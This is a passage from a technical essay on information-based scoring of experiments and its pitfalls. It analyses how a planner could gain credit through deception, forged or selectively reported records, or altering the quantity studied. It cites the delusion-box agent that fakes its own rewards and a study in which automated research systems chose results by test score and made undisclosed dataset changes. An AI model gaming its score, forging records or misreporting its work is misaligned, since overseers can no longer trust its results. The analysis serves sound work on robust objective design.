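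It is harder to prove the converse, that if one experiment is at least as good as another for everyone, adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for two hypotheses, which covers the protein question. Sherman and Stein extended it to experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that does not require the number of outcomes to be finite.

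The 1951 paper includes an easy test for comparing experiments with two outcomes and two hypotheses. Starting from even odds, each experiment can produce two posteriors. An experiment is more informative than another if its lower posterior is at least as low and its higher posterior is at least as high. The good assay leads to 5% or 95%, and the poor one to 40% or 60%, so the good assay is more informative. The assay without false positives leads to 23% or 100%, and the assay without misses to 0% or 77%, so neither is more informative.

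A doctor's decision shows what the ordering adds to a count of bits. Suppose the loss is 1 unit for treating a patient without the protein and 3 units for failing to treat a patient who has it. With the poor assay, the doctor should treat regardless of the result, because even after a negative result there is a 40% chance that the protein is present. Her expected loss is 0.5, the same as without an assay, though the assay yields 0.029 bits. With the good assay, she should treat only after a positive result, and her expected loss falls to 0.1. If the two losses were much more unequal, a doctor might treat everyone even with the good assay and gain nothing from it, but no doctor would do worse with it.

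Making the reagent thus improves the assay for every decision-maker, which is a much stronger sense of improvement than a rise in bits. Getting the permit by deception improves it in the same sense, because it also lowers the error rate from 40% to 5%. The two improved assays have identical probabilities under each hypothesis, so each is a garbling of the other with no noise added. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) calls such experiments "Blackwell equivalent".

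Blackwell proved that adding the same independent experiment to each of two experiments preserves their ordering. The reagent campaign and the permit campaign therefore remain equivalent if the laboratory follows each with the same ten independent tests.

Looser orderings don't separate the two assays either. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes that Blackwell's ordering leaves many experiments unranked and proposes a relaxed version that can compare more of them. Erich Lehmann's ordering also ranks more pairs, by considering only problems in which higher actions are more valuable in higher states. All these orderings use the probabilities of results under each hypothesis, which are the same for both assays.

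The result extends to information measures in general. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, sets minimum requirements for any such measure. It must be a real number and equal zero for an experiment that reveals nothing, and an experiment that is sufficient for another must score at least as high. Two equivalent experiments are each sufficient for the other, so their scores must be equal. Replacing entropy with an average variance, or with the expected loss from a wrong decision, would therefore still give the reagent and the permit equal scores.

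### Charging for steering

Ginebra compares experiments on statistical merit and explicitly leaves out costs that depend on the experiment. A designer can add such costs back, like the movement penalty in the sensor simulations, and subtract a penalty c from the score of any campaign that misleads a reviewer. This would break the tie, because the reagent campaign would still score 0.714 while the permit campaign would score 0.714 − c.

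This works, but the charge can't come from the same probabilities as the information score. Economists who study the price of information often want it to depend only on what an experiment reveals. *The Cost of Information* (2018) has an axiom that gives Blackwell-equivalent experiments the same cost, so a charge of that kind would be identical for the two assays. Charging for time and materials could even push the planner towards the omission, because preparing a reagent takes materials and a chemist's afternoon, while leaving a page out of an application costs almost nothing.

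The charge has to depend on a description of the action, such as "withholds a hazard estimate that the reviewer needs". Somebody has to write that description and decide which omissions it covers, since every application leaves out much that no reviewer would want to read. Those decisions set the criterion that separates preparation from steering, and the charge adds that criterion to the calculation.

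The size of the charge matters too. If the reagent is unavailable and c is 0.5 bits, the permit campaign still scores 0.214, compared with 0.057 for two runs of the poor assay. The charge would have to exceed 0.657 bits to change the planner's choice. For any yes/no question, a charge above 1 bit is enough, because no campaign can gain more than 1 bit. For an unknown with a thousand equally likely values, the limit is about 10 bits, so a charge large enough to act as a ban in one project may have little effect in another.

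A penalty that applies only when somebody detects the deception is even weaker. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a 5-bit penalty has an expected value of 0.5 bits, and the planner can lower that further by hiding the omission better. With a flat prohibition, the designer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty but still has to specify what is prohibited.

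## Falsified records and selected results

The information score gives a reagent and a misleading permit application equal credit because both lead to equally good data. The score offers some protection against forging readings or dropping unwelcome ones, since these usually make the data worse. A Bayesian learner that knows how its record was produced cannot gain information from a forgery, and it cannot expect a slanted search to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. Both guarantees assume that the learner's model of the record is correct, so neither holds for a learner that wrongly trusts its record.

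### What forgery does to information

Suppose a clerk turns the assay's reading Y into a record R, and can see the reading but not the specimen. The clerk may copy, alter or invent. In every case R depends on the target quantity θ only through Y, and the data-processing inequality applies:

I(θ; R) ≤ I(θ; Y)

The proof splits the joint information in two ways with the chain rule:

I(θ; Y, R) = I(θ; Y) + I(θ; R | Y) = I(θ; R) + I(θ; Y | R)

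The clerk's version R adds nothing about θ for someone who has the reading Y, so I(θ; R | Y) is zero. Therefore I(θ; R) = I(θ; Y) − I(θ; Y | R). The last term is the information about θ that the clerk destroyed, and it can't be negative.

In the protein example, the assay with the reagent yields 0.714 bits. If the clerk flips one reading in ten at random, the error rate rises from 5% to 14% and 0.416 bits remain. If the clerk writes "positive" every time, no information remains. But if the clerk reverses every reading, no information is lost, because this only swaps the two labels.

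The reversed record also shows that the inequality protects only the planner's own information. A planner could encrypt its log with a key that nobody else has, and it would keep all its information while everyone else would lose all of theirs. The inequality fails if the clerk has another source of knowledge, such as seeing the growth directly, because the record then no longer depends on the target only through the reading.

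### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what would happen if an agent could forge its own inputs. Their agent is an idealized program with unlimited computing power that picks actions to maximize a score. They put a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends the box a small program, and the box applies it to the world's output before the agent sees the result.

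They compared four agents that are scored in different ways. An agent that collects rewards programs the box to show the maximum reward. If it could expect an average reward of r̄ without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds when r̄ is 0.5. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations has the box show that the goal has been met. An agent that scores points for correct predictions has the box produce a sequence so regular that the agent never guesses wrong.

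The fourth agent seeks knowledge. It starts with a prior over possible worlds, and its score rises as its observations rule more of them out. Readings from outside can rule out worlds containing such a box, but a sequence the agent wrote itself can't, because all those worlds would show the same sequence. Ring and Orseau therefore conclude that the agent will not consistently use the box. They present this as an argument, not a full proof, and it concerns a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of the true world. They expect similar behavior from the version that has to learn which world it is in. In Muehlhauser's 2013 interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", since the agent already knows whatever it would put there.

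The 2011 agent had a flaw, however. It maximized the entropy of its inputs, H(Y), whereas expected information gain subtracts the noise, H(Y | θ). In a world without randomness the noise term is zero and the two scores coincide, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. With noise they come apart, as the protein example shows at even odds:

| Source of the reading | Uncertainty, H(Y) | Noise, H(Y \| θ) | Information |
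|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poor assay | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| Assay with reagent | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |

An agent scored on entropy has no reason to prefer the good assay to the coin. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it might stare at a detuned television forever, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) also describes such agents as distracted by noise. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this by scoring the agent on information gain instead. They showed that the new agent doesn't count noise as information and avoids inescapable traps. So a planner that uses this score with a correct model has no incentive to fill its own record with constants or random digits.

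This result concerns self-deception and gives no assurance about what the agent would put in other people's records. It also assumes that the agent knows about the forgery, but Orseau conceded in the same interview that an agent would find it hard to notice changes the environment makes to its memory.

### When the learner trusts a forged reading

Suppose someone overwrites the good assay's reading with a coin toss, and the learner doesn't know. The learner applies Bayes' rule to the false reading with a 5% error rate and moves from 50% to either 95% or 5%. The entropy of its belief falls from 1 bit to 0.286, so it records a gain of 0.714 bits. The true gain is zero, and half the time the learner is 95% sure of the wrong answer.

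A fall in entropy measures how confident the learner has become, even if that confidence has no connection with the specimen. Someone who knows the truth could instead score the learner by the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of the true answer changed. With an honest assay, that probability rises from 50% to 95% in 95% of cases, for a score of 0.926 bits, and drops to 5% in the rest, for a score of −3.322 bits. The average is again 0.714 bits. With the coin toss, the two outcomes are equally common, so the average is −1.198 bits.

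The designer's choice between these scores matters most when one program plans and another learns. Suppose the planner's reward is the fall in entropy that the learner reports. If the laboratory can't make the reagent, honestly running the poor assay earns 0.029 bits, while recording a coin toss as a reading from the good assay earns 0.714. A planner with an accurate model of the learner will predict the difference, so greater accuracy makes it more likely to choose the forgery.

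Counting the positive results is enough to catch a forger who writes "positive" in every record when only half should be, but it doesn't catch the coin toss, which also gives half positives. Repeating the assay on fresh portions of the same specimen would work better, since two honest readings agree 90.5% of the time and two coin tosses only 50%. Including specimens whose contents somebody already knows would also work, provided that the forger can't recognize them.

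### How far a search can push a false hypothesis

A researcher who never alters a reading might still hope to get a welcome answer by choosing what to test and when to stop. For a learner with a correct model, this can't work on average. Let H be a hypothesis and y the complete record of a campaign. Then

Σ p(y) p(H | y) = Σ p(H, y) = p(H)

The average posterior equals the prior. With the poor assay, for instance, a learner who starts at 50% ends at 60% half the time and at 40% the other half. Because y stands for the whole record, the equation holds under any rule for choosing or stopping experiments, as long as the learner knows the rule.

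An average reveals little about one unlucky campaign, but a similar argument also limits the probability of bad luck. If the campaign starts from even odds, the posterior odds equal p(y | H) / p(y | not H). Stopping with H at 95% or more means stopping at odds of at least 19 to 1, so each record at which this happens is at least 19 times as probable if H is true as if it is false. The same holds for the whole set of these records. The set's probability if H is true can't exceed 1, so its probability if H is false can't exceed 1/19, or about 5.3%.

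The good assay reaches this limit exactly. Suppose the protein is absent and a technician keeps testing fresh portions of the sample until the learner is 95% sure that it is present. Each positive multiplies the odds by 19 and each negative divides them by 19, so the technician needs one more positive than negatives. The first test gives that result 5% of the time. If the technician can go on forever, the chance of ever getting there is 0.05 / 0.95, which is 1/19. Unlimited persistence adds about a quarter of a percentage point. (Conventional significance tests lack this protection, which is why repeated looks at trial data need special rules.)

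For other priors, the limit is the prior odds divided by the odds the researcher hopes to reach. With a prior of 30%, the limit falls to 2.3%. When "H is false" covers many possibilities, the limit applies to their average, weighted by the prior, and individual possibilities can exceed it.

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) whether a Bayesian could design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis. With ordinary probabilities the answer is no, because the possible posteriors average to the prior and so can't all exceed it. They found that such an experiment can exist under a weaker theory in which probabilities need only add up over finitely many cases. In a standard example, a machine produces a whole number. If the hypothesis H is true, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability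 1/4, and so on. If H is false, every whole number is "equally likely", so each has probability zero. Whatever number comes out, it had positive probability under H and probability zero otherwise, so the learner becomes certain of H. *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) examines this seeming paradox.

Laboratory records are finite, so the paradox rarely arises in this pure form. But statisticians often use a flat prior over an infinite line for convenience, and such a prior can let an experimenter keep sampling until a false conclusion looks well supported.

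### Which selections a learner can ignore

Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) sets out when a learner can disregard the process that decided which data it would see. Write m for the pattern of missing readings, and split the readings into those the learner has and those it lacks. The full posterior is

p(θ | y_seen, m) ∝ p(θ) Σ p(y_seen, y_missing | θ) p(m | y_seen, y_missing)

where the sum runs over the possible missing values. Rubin's main condition is that the last factor doesn't depend on the missing values. It then comes out of the sum, cancels, and leaves the posterior the learner would have computed without considering the selection. He also requires that any unknown features of the selection process be independent, in the prior, of the quantity under study.

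A lookahead planner that chooses each experiment based on the readings already recorded meets the main condition, and so does a technician who stops at the first positive and logs every test. A technician who logs only the positive fails it, because whether a reading is recorded depends on its value.

Suppose the technician runs the good assay on five portions of the sample and reports a single result, "positive" if any of the five was positive. If the protein is present, the report is almost certain to be positive. If it is absent, the report is positive with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. A reader who sees a positive report and thinks the assay was run only once becomes 95% sure that the protein is present. When the protein is absent, this happens more than four times as often as it would if the assay had been run only once.

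A reader who knows the rule concludes only that the probability is 82%. The report gives that reader 0.577 bits on average, less than the 0.714 from one honest reading, although the laboratory did five times the work. Reporting all five readings would have given 0.993 bits. If the technician had kept testing without limit until a positive came up, the report would have given no information. So even to a fully informed planner, hiding the negatives looks like a waste of tests.

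Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion without requiring precise probabilities. Salow (2018), in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, considers someone who wants to believe that his colleagues like him and thinks of asking only his admirers. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the person can expect it, on average, to increase support for that claim, and he argues that nobody can intentionally conduct such an inquiry while aware of what they are doing. In his jury example, jurors know that the prosecution will present only incriminating facts, so a case no stronger than they expected should not raise their confidence in guilt.

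Salow sets aside several ways of shifting one's beliefs, including one that matters a great deal for automatic planners. A woman could ask a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, then forget having asked, so that the friend's remark would look like good evidence. A planner that deletes the log of its own selections puts everyone who later uses the data, possibly including itself, in her position. Salow also links his argument to the principle that people can always tell from their evidence what their evidence is, and he maintains that the argument holds if and only if the principle does. In a laboratory, that principle can easily fail, since a learner may have a reading without knowing how it was selected.

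### Wanting an answer and wanting a particular answer

A well-chosen experiment can sway even a fully informed audience. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

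The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and points to guilt three times in seven if the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%. When it does, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%, which is just enough to convict because the model assumes she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. When it points to innocence, she knows that the defendant is innocent. Her average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0 = 30%, as the theorem requires, but she convicts twice as often as she would if she knew the truth.

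| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% | 0.281 |
| Fully revealing | 30% | 100% | 0.881 |

The judge's verdicts are no more accurate than if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing. The prosecutor's investigation gives her only enough information to tip her decision. He doesn't falsify or hide anything, so the only objection is that he designed the investigation around the answer he wanted.

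A planner scored on information would choose the fully revealing investigation. Swapping the labels "guilty" and "innocent" leaves the score unchanged, so being 95% sure of guilt scores the same as being 95% sure of innocence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that full disclosure is best for a sender whose payoff is convex in the receiver's beliefs, meaning that the sender does at least as well, on average, when beliefs spread out towards certainty as when they stay in the middle. The fall in entropy is such a payoff.

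This is an advantage of the information score over one that rewards showing that a drug works. But a planner can still favour one answer indirectly, if that answer leads to more data. Suppose a compound has a 30% chance of being active, and a committee will pay for a large follow-up study only if a pilot leaves that chance at 50% or more. The follow-up would yield 5 bits about other parts of the target quantity. A fully revealing pilot scores 0.881 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.38 bits. A pilot designed like the prosecutor's investigation scores 0.281 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.28 bits, so the planner picks it, as it would whenever the follow-up is worth more than 2 bits. The planner has no instruction to prefer an active compound, but the score still favours a pilot that makes the compound look active as often as possible.

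### Wrong models

A correct model is a strong assumption, and honest mistakes can violate it as thoroughly as forgery does. In the earlier example, a technician repeats an assay until the learner is 95% sure that the protein is present, when it is absent. This time the assay is the poor one, with a 40% error rate, and the learner's model may have the wrong error rate.

| Error rate in the learner's model | Extra positives needed to reach 95% | Chance of ever getting there |
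|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 67% |
| 30% | 4 | 20% |
| 40% (correct) | 8 | 4% |

"Extra positives" means positives minus negatives, and the chance that positives ever lead by k is (0.4 / 0.6)ᵏ. With the correct model, the chance stays under the 1/19 limit. With the 5% model, it is 2/3, even though every reading is genuine and the technician logs them all.

Adaptive planning adds a danger because a wrong model also determines which data are collected. Sloman and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied a problem familiar from other branches of machine learning, in which a learner that picks its own data ends up with an unrepresentative sample. They knew of no earlier work that explicitly studied it in Bayesian experimental design. They report that the bias appears when the learner's model is wrong, and that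 it is weaker in models that assume noisier observations. The table shows a similar benefit on a small scale. A learner that assumes 30% errors is still wrong about the assay, but it is misled far less often than one that assumes 5%.

A simple field trial shows how the planner's choices can make matters worse. Suppose a planner assumes that extra crop yield is proportional to the dose of fertilizer, and that every plot is equally noisy. Under these assumptions the largest dose gives the most information about the slope, so the planner gives every plot the largest dose, 10 units. In fact the extra yield is one tenth of the square of the dose. The extra yield at a dose of 10 is therefore 10, so the planner estimates a slope of 1 and predicts an extra yield of 5 at a dose of 5, where the true figure is 2.5. More plots at the top dose only make the planner more certain of the wrong slope. Ten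 plots at doses from 1 to 10 would also give a wrong slope under this model, about 0.79, but plotting their readings would reveal the curve.

The planner did nothing wrong in this trial by its own reckoning. It had no preferred slope and reported every result. Rubin's condition held because each choice of dose depended only on recorded data. That condition lets a learner ignore how the doses were chosen if the rest of its model is right, but here the rest of the model was wrong.

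### Selective reporting by AI research systems

Automated research programs already select results in ways their readers can't see. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can carry out machine-learning projects and write them up without human help. To rule out memorized answers, they invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes.

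Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit methods on the training data, choose between them on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to see how well the chosen method does on new cases. Choosing between methods by their test scores is like running an experiment in five test tubes and reporting only the best result.

Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects and took five candidate results from each, ranked in the same order on every measure. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose from each version ten times, making 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way in both.

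| Candidate by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. The experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates a published result, because reversed scores are far more extreme than anything chance would produce. With a test set of 10,000 cases, like the one in the study, the inflation could be small. If five methods all had a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors, the best test score among them would be about half a percentage point too high on average. With 100 test cases,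 it would be about five points too high.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system looked at the test data during training. They also asked the systems to pick four of 20 datasets for an evaluation. When the instructions included the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's picks came from the easiest fifth, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four datasets on the list. In another test, the systems could report either of two equally valid measures of accuracy. Whenever a particular one was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one, even when the other would have looked better, which looks more like carelessness than a preference for favorable results.

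The most serious fault, discovered by accident, was that both systems sometimes changed the dataset without disclosing it. To detect cheating, Luo and colleagues had flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no honest method should have scored much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.48% in another. In these four runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory made similar undisclosed substitutions in two of its 20 runs. Like the learner with the overwritten assay, readers of the papers that omitted these changes would be applying a sound rule of inference to numbers that don't mean what they appear to.

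Access to the whole record makes faults easier to detect. Luo and colleagues gave a language model equal numbers of projects with and without each of four faults, some of which they had planted themselves. The model's verdicts were right 51.4% of the time when it had only the finished paper, which is close to guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For one fault, selection by test score, the model caught 32% of the faulty projects with the paper alone and 67% with the logs and code added.

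These figures come from only two systems, both from 2025, and one automated auditor. Even with the full record, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags would be correct, so people would still have to check each one. The logs also help only if they are accurate, which nobody can assume if the system can edit them.

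## Changing the thing under study

The count of live fish in a poisoned pond was accurate but measured the wrong quantity. The fixed-target criterion is meant to prevent this. Before the campaign starts, the people responsible must choose the quantity to be learned, and no action in the campaign may alter it.

The definition of the quantity must include a date. "The number of fish in the pond" can mean the number now or the number when the campaign began, and poisoning the pond changes only the first. Once the people responsible have chosen to measure the number of fish at noon on 1 June, the planner can't change that number on 2 June. It can still destroy evidence about the number, but it gets no credit if doing so makes a later count easy.

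### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the most exact version of this idea, though for a related problem. It studies an agent that has to learn its reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, while already trying to score well. If the agent's actions affect which rule it learns, it can push the learning towards a rule that is easy to satisfy.

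Write h for a complete history of actions and observations, μ for a possible environment and ξ for the prior over environments. A learning process ρ assigns probabilities to reward functions R once the history is complete. It is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum runs over environments. The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. With the target quantity θ in place of R, this is the fixed-target criterion in mathematical form.

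A weaker property looks only at averages. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history hₘ, the sum

Σ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. An agent with an unriggable process can't expect to push the result in a chosen direction. For a fixed target this follows from the rule that the average posterior equals the prior, but a target that moves need not obey that rule.

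In the running example, a child can ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer decides the question. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on what the parents would say.

| Prior over the parents' answers | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, at even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
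| Mother certainly says banker, father doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already there. If the mother will certainly say banker and the father doctor, the child picks a career by picking a parent. If the parents answer independently and each says banker half the time, the child can't make banking more likely, but the choice of parent still affects the result. In a world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, while one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. No η can match both outcomes, because it would have to give banking a probability of both 1 and 0 in that world.

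Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging the first formula over histories gives an expression that doesn't contain π. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one, on a large enough set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history, so the two processes lead to the same best behaviour.

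This converse doesn't help a planner scored on information. For the independent parents, the constructed process uses blends of the banker and doctor reward functions. If both parents would say banker, the blend is 1.5 times the banker's function minus 0.5 times the doctor's, and if they would disagree, it is half of each. After a child hears the mother say "banker", these two blends are equally likely, and their average is exactly the banker's function. But the child's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0 in the original process, while it falls from 1.5 bits to 1 in the constructed one. The construction preserves the average reward function but not the entropy, so an information planner needs the stronger property.

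A simulation showed that influence can do harm even without rigging. The researchers placed the parents on a small grid, with the father nearer to the agent than the mother, and treated the mother's answer as the correct one. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent learned to ask the father because the walk was shorter. The agent valued this plan at 5.2, but it was worth 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer. An agent that treated only the mother's answer as relevant scored 5.0.

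That second agent used a general repair, which the paper illustrates with an envelope. An agent told to maximize whatever reward will be written in the envelope in an hour can write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to what would have been written had nobody turned the agent on, the agent learns nothing about the answer by forging the note. The same wording works for a future target, such as next spring's fish count, that a planner's own forecast might otherwise alter. However, nobody can observe what would have happened, so someone has to estimate it from a model or an untouched comparison pond.

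### The share of patients who respond

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, and a drug works for either 20% or 80% of them, with equal probability. The target quantity is the share who respond, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Giving a patient the drug shows without error whether they respond.

An honest campaign might test three patients picked at random. In 52% of campaigns, all three give the same result, which raises the probability of the favoured answer to 98.5% and leaves 0.115 bits of uncertainty. In the other 48%, the results split two to one, so the favoured answer has a probability of 80% and 0.722 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.406 bits, so the campaign gains an average of 0.594 bits.

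Alternatively, the planner could have the pharmacy give everyone the drug and remove from the register anyone who doesn't respond. Suppose the learner never sees how many patients the pharmacy removed or how many are left. It is now certain that every patient on the register responds. But its record would look the same whether the drug worked for 20% or 80% at the start, so it has learned nothing about the original patients.

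| Action | Bits left about the current register | Bits gained about the original register |
|---|---|---|
| Test three patients | 0.406 | 0.594 |
| Remove non-responders, keep no count | 0 | 0 |
| Remove non-responders and count them | 0 | 1 |

The removal pays off for a planner whose score is

H(θ_start) − H(θ_end | R)

where R is the record, θ_start is the share at the beginning and θ_end is the share at the end. This subtracts the uncertainty left about one quantity from the initial uncertainty about another. It gives the uncounted removal a full bit and the honest test 0.594. The expected information gain about the original share, I(θ_start; R), gives them 0 and 0.594. If no action can change the share, the two scores are equal, which makes it easy for a designer to write down the wrong one without noticing.

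Using a proper information gain about the current share, I(θ_end; R), would not solve the problem. It scores the uncounted removal at zero, since anyone who knows the plan can predict a share of 100%. But a planner with separate lists of responders and non-responders could spin a wheel with 1,024 slots, readmit patients in whichever mixture came up, and log the result. That would score 10 bits about the current share, although the original question was worth only one bit.

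Removing the non-responders clearly fails the test for rigging, because the expected share of responders is 50% if the planner tests patients and 100% if it removes the non-responders. A more subtle removal scheme passes. Suppose the question is whether most patients on the register respond, and the planner chooses at the outset between testing patients and tossing a coin. On heads the pharmacy removes everyone who doesn't respond, and on tails it removes everyone who does. The probability of a yes is still one half, as it was beforehand, and the learner ends up certain of the answer. But the coin determined that answer, so the learner is like the child who asked the father a question that only the mother could settle.

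Counting the patients who leave changes the result. If the pharmacy reports that it struck off 2,000 names, we know that the drug worked for 80%, and the campaign has in effect tested everyone. (Trial organizers sometimes exclude patients openly in a run-in period before the main comparison.) Removing patients and counting them therefore gives a better estimate of the original share than testing three patients, regardless of how it affects the people removed. The criterion only guards against changing the question, so someone else has to protect the patients.

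### Altered specimens and unaltered targets

Biologists often change their specimens. They disable a gene in a mouse, a procedure called a knockout, to find out what the gene does in mice that still have it. They take an enzyme out of a cell and purify it to learn how it works inside cells. They also inbreed mice until the animals are nearly identical.

The fixed-target criterion allows this because the target in these cases isn't a property of the altered specimen. Disabling a gene in forty mice, for example, doesn't change the gene's function in other mice. In the register example, by contrast, the planner altered the collection that the question was about.

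Some experiments go further and produce effects that hardly occur outside a laboratory. Ian Hacking argued in *The creation of phenomena* (1983) that scientists often create the phenomena that become the centrepieces of theory. But in a remark quoted in *Did Hacking Convert?*, he wrote that he "did not think of electrons being created", though he did think the photoelectric effect was created "in a pure state". In that effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal.

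An experimenter can create a phenomenon without changing the target of the study if the question is conditional. "What happens when light of this colour strikes clean zinc?" has an answer whether or not anyone cleans the zinc. The experimenter sets up the condition but doesn't determine what follows from it. How often this happens in nature is a different question, and the frequency in a laboratory full of lamps would be a badly wrong answer to it.

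Artificiality is not a fault in itself, either. Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, discusses a 1988 experiment in which people rated cartoons while holding a pen in their teeth or their lips. Holding it in the teeth contracts the muscles used in smiling. To keep participants from thinking of themselves as smiling, the researchers told them the study was about coping with an impaired hand. The researchers wanted to find out whether facial muscles can affect an emotion directly, without the person noticing the smile, and they used the artificial set-up to isolate that effect.

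On Feest's account, an inference from such data is sound only if the manipulation affected the intended variable, the measurement measured the intended variable, and nothing else distorted the result. An experimental artefact arises when researchers wrongly believe that these conditions hold. Her clearest example of changing the thing under study is the mesosome. For some years, biochemists thought they had found a new structure inside bacteria, but their method of preparing samples for the electron microscope had produced it. They had changed the specimens but took the result to show what untreated bacteria contain.

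Whether something is an artefact also depends on the research question. According to WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*, the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen define an artefact as the result of a deviant causal process that disrupts the usual link between the observation and the thing under study. In their definition, the researcher's purpose determines which links are the right ones. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on a sonogram. The sparkles are artefacts to someone mapping the kidney's anatomy, since nothing in the kidney sparkles, but they are evidence to a doctor looking for stones. A planner therefore needs to know what the study is trying to find out before it can tell which effects of its own actions spoil the data.

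### Inferring the original from the altered

These cases suggest that altering specimens is acceptable when the planner models the inference back to the original target and somebody checks it. Suppose a yes/no question about unaltered mice has even odds, and a knockout experiment gives the right answer with probability q, whichever answer is right. The experiment then yields 1 − h(q) bits about the unaltered mice. At q = 95% this is 0.714 bits, as with the good protein assay, and at 60% it is 0.029 bits. A planner that assumes the altered mice are a perfect guide to the unaltered ones counts 1 bit in both cases.

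The uncounted removal fails here because every possible original share leads to the same final register. No measurement of that register, however precise, can recover the original share.

For differences between groups of people, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when an inference of this kind is valid. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, then

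P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here z is the age group, the star marks New York, and do(x) means that everyone receives treatment x, whatever they would have chosen. Suppose 80% of younger people and 30% of older people respond to the treatment. If three-quarters of the people in Los Angeles are younger, the response rate there is 67.5%. If a quarter of New Yorkers are younger, the formula gives a response rate of 42.5% for them without a trial in New York.

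The same formula gives the wrong answer if z is a score on a language test that merely tends to rise with age. Suppose half the people in each city are older, so that the true response rate is 55% in both. In Los Angeles, 80% of older people and 20% of younger people score high, so 40% of high scorers and 70% of low scorers respond. New Yorkers learn the language earlier, and 80% of them score high. Reweighting by score predicts a response rate of 46% in New York, but the unadjusted Los Angeles figure of 55% is correct. No one could detect the mistake from the scores alone, because an older population could have produced the same rise.

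Pearl and Bareinboim therefore require a causal diagram in which an extra arrow points to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Omitting an arrow assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable has an extra arrow, the results of the Los Angeles trial can't be applied to New York. Pearl and Bareinboim consider only differences that arise naturally and leave man-made selection to other work, but reweighting can't correct for the selection in the shortened register. The pharmacy selected patients by their response, so all the younger patients and all the older ones now respond, and any weighted average of the two rates is 100%.

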